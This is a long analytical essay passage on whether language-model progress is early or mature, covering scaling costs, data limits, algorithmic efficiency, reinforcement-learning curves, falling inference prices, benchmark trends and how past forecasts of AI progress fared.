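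*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the sources it learns from. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever source is good at the task, and in skill generalization it goes beyond what any of its sources could do. In experiments with simulated experts, more varied data helped. Generalization matters most for the dispute, because voting and selection can only bring out the best of what people already know.

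Chess programs went far beyond human play without imitating it more closely. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, and needed no human games. Its training therefore included the results of moves that no person would have played, which a collection of human games doesn't contain.

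## What further gains cost, and whether the inputs can keep growing

AlphaZero needed no human games, but somebody had to pay for the computers on which it played millions of its own. Language models also improve only when somebody pays for more computation, text or research. By almost every measure, each gain costs more than the last, as people who call the technique mature point out, so it matters whether these inputs can keep growing.

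### Why each gain takes a multiple

Suppose developers always divide their computing budget between parameters and text in the best way. In the Chinchilla formula with its corrected constants, the part of the loss above the floor then depends on the computation C as

$$L - E = k\,C^{-0.178}$$

where k is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies this gap by 0.66, whether C was small or large to begin with, and halving the gap takes 49 times the computation. If chips and methods stayed the same, a company that had spent $1 million on a model would need $49 million to halve the gap and $2.4 billion to halve it again.

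A relation of this kind is called a power law, and it has the same shape at every scale. Unlike an S-curve, it has no midpoint, so even someone who knew the whole curve couldn't use it to say how far along a technique was. Researchers found power laws in language models before GPT-3, and ChatGPT and reasoning models followed in later years. Progress was rapid then despite steeply rising costs, so such costs alone can't show that the technique is mature now.

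The speed of progress depends on how fast the inputs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gap halves about every 2.8 years. If computation only doubled each year, halving the gap would take 5.6 years.

### Money, chips and power

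Estimates of how fast training costs are growing differ considerably. Raffel cites Epoch AI's figure of a fivefold annual rise, which would have made a training run about 200 times as expensive between GPT-4, in March 2023, and July 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's database over the same period and finds roughly a tenfold rise, or about a doubling each year. Poleg adjusts for inflation, but this explains little of the difference. Growth may have slowed, or the database may lack good estimates for the newest models, about which companies disclose little.

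The cost of one run also understates what a developer spends on training. In Poleg's chart the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Raffel cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. Much of the difference presumably pays for experiments, failed runs and other models. If the cost of a run rises fivefold a year, it will go from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions in four years, but if it only doubles each year, the same increase will take more than nine years.

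A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Two fivefold increases in capacity would require 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear reactors, and cost $950 billion to build and equip at the same prices. Companies have to spend nearly all of this money before the data centers do any work. Growth therefore depends on what investors expect from future models, and it could stop well before engineers reach a technical limit, as it did in the American space program.

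Chip manufacturing capacity is another limit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI chips already took up about 15% of the factories' capacity. That leaves fewer than three doublings before AI uses all of it, after which growth depends on better chips and new factories. Redwood expected growth in computation to slow by around 2029 and progress in AI to slow perhaps two or three years after that. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. Both forecasts allow for a few more years of fast growth after 2026, but neither supports expecting decades of it.

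### Text

Text is the input with the best-known limit. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun claims that models already train on almost all public text, but his figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens is at most a tenth of the 300 trillion. The estimate is higher partly because it allows for training on the same text several times. Developers also leave out much of the web because its quality is so poor.

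A rough calculation gives a similar date. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 740 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, which appeared in July 2024. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year, developers would reach that size in early 2029. Many companies use more text per parameter to train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, and these companies would use up the text sooner.

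The forecast has changed once since 2022, when Villalobos's group expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Researchers have since learned that carefully filtered web pages can replace much of the text they used to consider high-quality. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text.

Developers have also turned to synthetic data, or model-generated text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Beren suspects that Llama 2 retains far more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which people don't consider worth measuring.

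Synthetic text can't supply facts missing from the model that generates it. But a model can generate many solutions to a problem and a program can keep only the correct ones, so the selected text is better than the model's usual output. This works best in mathematics and programming, as does reinforcement learning. A shortage of human text therefore seriously limits how much models can learn about the world from text, but it has much less effect on how well they can learn to solve problems that a program can check.

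### How much better methods depend on scale

Better methods could in principle make up for slower growth in the other inputs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hundreds of models and estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The main estimate assumes that a better method saves the same share of computation in a small model as in a large one.

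Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and compared the results with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that Transformers displaced. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenization brought the total to about 76.

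A comparison of LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage grows with scale because the two networks follow power laws with different exponents. If the trend is extended to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, which is well below that of the largest, the early Transformer has a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every size contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla's balance, the two changes that help more at larger sizes.

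The figure of 352 is rough, because the networks in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters and a small error in either exponent would change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the exponents and found their effect negligible. But such changes are hard to detect in their historical data, because later models usually had both better methods and larger budgets. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, though they don't establish exactly how much it grows.

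If Gundlach's group is right, part of the gain that researchers credit to better methods depended on having more computation, so slower growth in computing would also slow the measured progress in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough computation to use them. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more computers. That would weaken the argument that models will soon speed up their own development. However, the paper treats the evidence that gains from methods depend on scale as conclusive, which is too strong for experiments on such small networks.

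How much one design outperforms another can depend on scale, which also gives some support to the view that large language models are an early form of sequence prediction. In a small test, the Transformer would have looked like a modest improvement on the LSTM. Researchers may already have tried designs that would do far better at a large size and dropped them because they were unremarkable or worse at a small one.

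Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers of the same size. Someone could therefore measure rapid progress against an old method long after developers had stopped finding better ones.

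Some apparent progress in methods is due to better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article by Patel and a co-author, compared openly published training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that improvements in data mattered more than changes to the model. The oldest dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, while recent ones draw on the whole internet and use a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. Patel and the co-author warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant. But if most of the progress did come from selecting text, it is unclear how much more the selection can improve.

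Some estimates of progress in methods rose sharply in late 2025. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, found that the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability had fallen 16- to 60-fold a year, though its author believed the figure was nearer 20. Catching up is easier than leading, because a later developer knows the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that relaxing the usual assumptions can change some estimates nearly tenfold. These estimates all indicate that methods improved, but they are too uncertain to show whether better methods could sustain progress if spending stopped growing.

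### The curves of reinforcement learning

In January 2025 Amodei called reinforcement learning "very early on the scaling curve". Later that year Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to measure such a curve. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, to the computation C spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

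R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose training can raise a score from 20% to 60% and B is 1. Increasing computation from a hundredth of C_mid to a tenth adds about 3 points, each of the next two tenfold increases adds about 16, and the one after that adds only about 3, so this curve, unlike a power law, has an early and a late part.

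The experiments used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the score at 100,000 hours. The best recipe had a ceiling of about 61% on held-out problems.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe and the model, and was not a limit on reinforcement learning as a whole. One baseline levelled off at 52%, and computing the network's last step with more precise numbers raised that to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning. Some recipes that looked better early on did worse in the long run. Progress with each recipe and model levels off, but developers can raise the ceiling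 by changing them, at least for now. Khatri and colleagues drew their test and training problems from the same collection, so the curves don't measure how well the models handle unfamiliar tasks.

It is also hard to tell where a model is on its curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only after far more training than most researchers can afford. Before then, a formula in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points fits just as well as one that levels off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they did less well on programming and planning. To tell whether reinforcement learning is near its beginning or its end, a forecaster needs to know what happens at ten or a hundred times that computation.

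Amodei's claim was mainly about cost, which is easier to check. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from giving OpenAI's reasoning models more reinforcement learning with the gains from letting them reason longer. He found that matching the gain from reasoning 100 times as long typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition, four tenfold increases in training raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. Ord thinks such increases were possible only because companies started with almost no reinforcement learning, and that they will soon be impractical. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every question.

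His rule relies on a few charts that OpenAI published, so the figure of 10,000 may not hold for other tasks. The point about the starting level is better supported. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's experiment without human-written solutions used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total computation by about a third. Another tenfold increase would then have multiplied the total by 3.5, and the next by eight. OpenAI had already used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4, both in 2025.

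It is no longer safe to say that reinforcement learning has only begun. Spending on it was still at an early stage in January 2025, but the largest companies have probably since made most of the increases they could easily afford. The method is still far from settled, since changing one detail of the arithmetic could raise a model's maximum performance by nine points. Further progress therefore depends more on better training methods and new kinds of tasks than it did when companies could simply spend more.

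### Cheaper copies and a more expensive frontier

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that expensive reasoning quickly becomes cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

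Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then compared models with similar scores. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the record-holding model rose three- to eighteenfold. Both can happen at once. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

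Better methods account for only part of the fall in price. Anyone can run an open model, so competition keeps profits low and prices mostly follow costs. For open models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. Without the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was 3.2-fold a year, with an uncertainty range from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure the most weight in its forecast but notes that it is much lower than other measures.

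*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far slower decline. It uses 21,024 list prices and a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate what buyers pay per token for a given level of ability. This price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Leaving out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training made the decline slower in every version of the estimate.

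A yearly gain of 2 in the table means that the same result costs half as much a year later.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation for a given performance | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on training | The same, from the improvements they could identify | 2.1 |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* | Training computation to match an earlier model | 16–60 |
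| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Running a model with a given score | 5–10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | The part of that due to better methods | About 3 |
| Emberson and Roodman, as Zhu reports | The cheapest way to a given performance | 13 |
| Zhu | The average price per token at a given ability | 1.7 |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Someone looking for the cheapest model that can do a particular job benefits whenever a cheaper one appears, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Price per token also doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes. Zhu withdrew an earlier result about the price of a completed task because he had token counts from only one summer and had applied them to all the earlier months.

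Falling prices can support either reading. In a mature industry, companies compete to supply a known product at lower cost. Airliners kept getting more fuel-efficient after they had stopped getting faster. Making a smaller model that matches last year's best one is similar work, since developers know what they are aiming for. But old techniques rarely become three times as efficient every year. Gains that large suggest that the first models to reach an ability are very inefficient and that developers are still learning how to build them. Cheaper models also lower the cost of the next round of research, because reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts.

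How quickly models improve at a fixed price is more informative. If efficiency gains only made copies cheaper, progress at a fixed price would stop once the copies had caught up with the best model that price could buy. In Gundlach's price data, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast at a fixed price as they did without a price limit. On competition mathematics and repairs to real software, the records rose only 12 to 14% faster than scores at a fixed price, although the software result relies on very few models. Redwood Research found that progress would have been about as fast if companies had never spent more than a set fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. The longer tasks that models completed were not more expensive relative to human labor, but models complete few long tasks, and the ones they complete are probably those that happen to be cheap.

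These results favor the early-stage reading for mathematics and programming, but less so for science questions. However, half of the price decline that Zhu measured came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered his data. His index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026, but its movements are so uneven that seven months are too few to tell whether the decline has ended or only paused between releases.

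## What each reading predicted, and what happened

Forecasters have also had to judge whether stalls in the models' abilities were lasting or temporary, and many of them wrote down their answers. Progress should have slowed by now if language models are mature, and continued or sped up if they are at an early stage. Judging both sides by the same standard means counting a forecast as wrong if it was wrong as written, even when the forecaster has a good explanation, and giving no credit for a claim that no result could contradict.

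### What experts expected in 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organized a contest for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They predicted the best score any model would have in June 2022 on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and on MATH, a set of problems from American high-school math competitions. The blog Planned Obsolescence collected the results.

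| Test | Earlier best score | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did. In mid-2022, after seeing one big jump in scores, he made new forecasts for the following July. These were much better, with both results near the middle of the range he had given.

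It was harder to predict what the models would be able to do. In a mid-2022 survey, experts expected it to be years before a model could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later. Experts in a 2016 survey had also underestimated progress in language, but they had overestimated progress in games and robotics.

In a tournament in late 2022, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. The blog Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted a run of more than $1 billion by 2025. By July 2026, the most expensive run in Poleg's chart had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The tournament's forecast was already too low four years before 2030, and the blog's was probably too high, at least for a single run.

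Carlini made the same mistake as most experts. From about 2018 to 2021 he told audiences that language models were fun toys without practical use, and he kept this view after GPT-3 and even after PaLM, a Google model that could explain jokes. In a 2025 essay he wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He advises anyone who believes that models have a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific thing models will never do, and to give up the belief if a model does it.

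### Two ways to measure progress over years

A single test is useful for only a few years. MMLU appeared in September 2020, and by March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, close to the 89.8% its designers expected of experts in each subject. Nobody can forecast the scores of much later models because, as *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out, nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them.

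Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that the score of model m on test b follows

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the test, and a how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Old and new models may never have taken the same test, but the tests overlap enough to put all of them on one scale.

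GPT-4 scores 125.8 on that scale, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate has been fairly steady since then, at about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

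METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures ability in hours of human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and it succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). These figures give β ≈ 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours.

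METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The revision also raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 137 minutes to 214. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The longest horizons are the least reliable, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at almost everything, a few results on the longest tasks can move its horizon by many hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, uses longer tasks. Its main result, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's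 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, is that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For many of the new tasks, however, METR relies on estimates of how long people would need, so a horizon of a week is a much rougher figure than GPT-5's two hours.

### Forecasts of a wall

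Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", sets no date, but its title is in the present tense, so it is fair to judge it by the next year or so. The 50% score on MATH came three months later, and GPT-4 raised the MMLU record from 68% to 86.4% within about a year. The essay failed as a forecast that progress would stop. His warning that scaling laws might break was sound, but he did not predict when they would.

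In 2024 Marcus claimed that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. By Epoch AI's index, progress sped up in April of that year. His claim holds up better if it refers only to enlarging pretrained models, since GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was disappointing by that standard. Carlini noticed that even OpenAI, in its technical report, said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. He also took the absence of Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had expected to release in 2024, as a possible sign that increasing size was no longer worthwhile. But the reasoning models that had appeared in the meantime made progress by other means. Marcus may have been right about enlarging pretrained models, but anyone who used his claim to predict what language models would be able to do was wrong.

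In March 2025 Ruthenis made the most detailed forecasts on this side, in *A Bear Case*. One forecast was too optimistic about the models, as he mostly expected them to beat FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2025. They were still well short of doing so at that point, and solved nearly all of its hardest problems only in September 2026.

He also expected GPT-5 to be a smaller step from GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been from GPT-4. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on Epoch AI's index, so he could be right only if GPT-4.5 had already covered more than half of that distance, which would be odd for a model he called not much better than GPT-4. He could discount the index, because he had predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" for the models after GPT-5. But then his forecast needs another test. He offered one, whether agents can stay on track in long and complicated work,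 and the results have gone against him. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026.

Ruthenis's view that reinforcement learning would not carry over to work that is hard to check has held up best. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results support Ruthenis only partly, because a low score in one month doesn't show whether the models are improving. He also expected the rival views to lose most of their credibility by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

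In August 2025, GPT-5 caused another round of talk about a plateau, because its 50% horizon was only 25% longer than that of the previous best model, Grok 4. In the discussion that tdo started, a commenter called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others had published in April. The scenario's curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, and the commenter could not see how a model would get that far in the same year. No model did, so the commenter was right about 2025. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, dates an 80% horizon of four hours to early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose. Still, the curve was only a few months ahead of the measurements, and the commenter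 was wrong to think it had been refuted.

### Forecasts of fast growth

Gwern predicted what would happen in the two years after May 2022 and later added corrections. He was right that training runs costing $10 million would become ordinary, and that models would soon generate convincing video, speech and music. He also suggested having a model answer each question several times, then training it on the answers that most of its attempts agreed on. Developers have since had great success with similar methods.

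He says his most important mistake was expecting the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. Half a year later ChatGPT came out, and its success panicked them into doing just that. In his defense, he writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. That is probably true, but the forecast was still wrong. He also thought that very large image models would stop falling for adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool them. By 2025 nobody had shown this, and researchers had largely stopped working on it. Few of his forecasts came with a probability, which makes them easier to defend than the superforecasters' numbers. On the whole he was right about what larger models would be able to do and often wrong about what companies and researchers would do with them.

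*AI 2027* is much more specific. It describes, month by month, how AI speeds up AI research until AI is far better than people at everything by the end of 2027. One of its first predictions was a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August 2025. GPT-5 reached about 75%. When Kokotajlo's team graded the scenario in 2026, progress on the quantities it could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. That average overstates the scenario's accuracy because it includes inputs such as the building of data centers. AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that time.

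In November 2026 the team reversed its judgment, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Lifland's conclusion that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland moved his estimate for an AI that could take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. If METR is right, the team first predicted progress that was too fast and then overcorrected.

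Under strict scoring, *AI 2027* missed its early checkpoints, and its main forecast is not due until the end of 2027. METR's estimate doesn't reverse those misses, because it covers only one quantity at one company and is much less certain than a SWE-bench score.

People who expected fast growth also expected it to slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth in horizons would return to a slower pace that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

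### How quickly tests wear out

FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, were supposed to remain too hard for AI for years. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI released them in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected the test in the meantime, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty problems may explain some of the early failures, but they can't explain most of the rise.

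ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. It consists of small games without instructions, and people can work out all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On the day of its release in September, GPT-6 Astra got two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both scores came from the same network. For the lower score, the foundation connected Astra to the games with the standard software it uses for every company's models. For the higher score, it used software with OpenAI-designed features that manage what the model keeps in its context during a long game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in half a year is mostly due to better models.

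The other 37 points came from software. This fits the claim that people use existing models crudely, because Astra could already do nearly everything the test required once a program managed its context well. It also makes forecasting harder, because the 99.9% score reflects both the network and the program. Someone who attributes all of it to the network will overestimate how fast language models themselves improve. Someone who tested Astra only with the standard software could have made the opposite mistake and concluded that it couldn't solve the remaining games.

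High scores also don't guarantee that people will like a model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants. Most of the reactions he collected were negative.

### Progress in real work

In September 2026 Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its research pace. When it released Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate six weeks later was higher, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed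 about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain.

METR also gave reasons to doubt the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case for themselves. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

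Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up for much of this time. This matters for judging the technique's age, because a company that starts behind can double its pace while the world's best models improve no faster than before. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI's version gives 16.4 for the more recent period, an acceleration of 17% at most. But Epoch AI's index may lag because it can't include models that companies keep private.

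Naam's main criticism is that test results greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He used data that Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers to calculate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

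OpenAI's data look better at a lower standard of success. From March to October 2026, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A rough calculation can apply METR's formula to these figures, taking a middle length for each group of tasks:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
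| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the pace in METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80% values are extrapolations, because each month has only two groups of tasks, but the one for October agrees with Naam's figure. Progress this year has been fast for people who want an occasional success on a hard problem but slight for those who want to hand over small jobs without checking them.

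Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress. The rate also varies with the type of work. In one breakdown that OpenAI published, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Companies outside the industry have been slower to benefit. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were using agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of all American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures are evidence against forecasts of a sudden economic transformation, but only weak evidence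 about how much better the models can get, since factories were also slow to benefit from the electric motor.

### What steady growth on an index can show

The shape of the progress curve depends on the scale. On Epoch AI's index it is a straight line, which looks like a technique that is neither taking off nor levelling off. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so fourteen points a year are nearly three doublings, or a sevenfold increase. The same progress is therefore linear in points but exponential in hours, and neither unit is the right one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Without such units, nobody can use the shape of the curve to tell whether language models are before or after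 the midpoint of an S-curve.

The index also doesn't account for computation, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models while the index rose steadily. A slowdown in the index would therefore be good evidence of maturity only if computation were still growing that fast.

The index also does not separate the gains from different methods. Suppose pretraining contributes 10, 6 and 2 points in three successive years, and reinforcement learning contributes 0, 4 and 8. The index rises by 10 points every year, even though the gains from pretraining have nearly run out by the third. Something like this may have happened after 2024. If so, the people who said pretraining was levelling off and those who said progress would continue were both right.

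Because the index puts all the models on one scale, it can still test forecasts that progress would stop or slow sharply by a certain date. Every such forecast that has come due since 2022 has been wrong by this measure. This result applies only to the kinds of task in the index, nearly all of which have checkable answers.

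## What the age of a technique tells a forecaster

Forecasts that language models were about to stop improving have been wrong since 2022, but such a forecast will eventually be correct, because nothing can keep doubling forever. A forecaster can estimate when the growth will end from the shape of its curve or from how long it has already lasted. Both methods are popular because they require little knowledge of how language models work.

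### Looking for the bend

In its early stretch a logistic curve looks like an exponential one, and a short calculation shows how closely. Dividing the logistic formula by the exponential that it follows at first gives

$$\frac{y_{\text{logistic}}}{y_{\text{exponential}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(t-t_0)}} = 1-\frac{y_{\text{logistic}}}{L}$$

where L is the limit. So the logistic curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the limit that it has reached. At a hundredth of the limit it is 1% too low, at a tenth 10%, and at half 50%.

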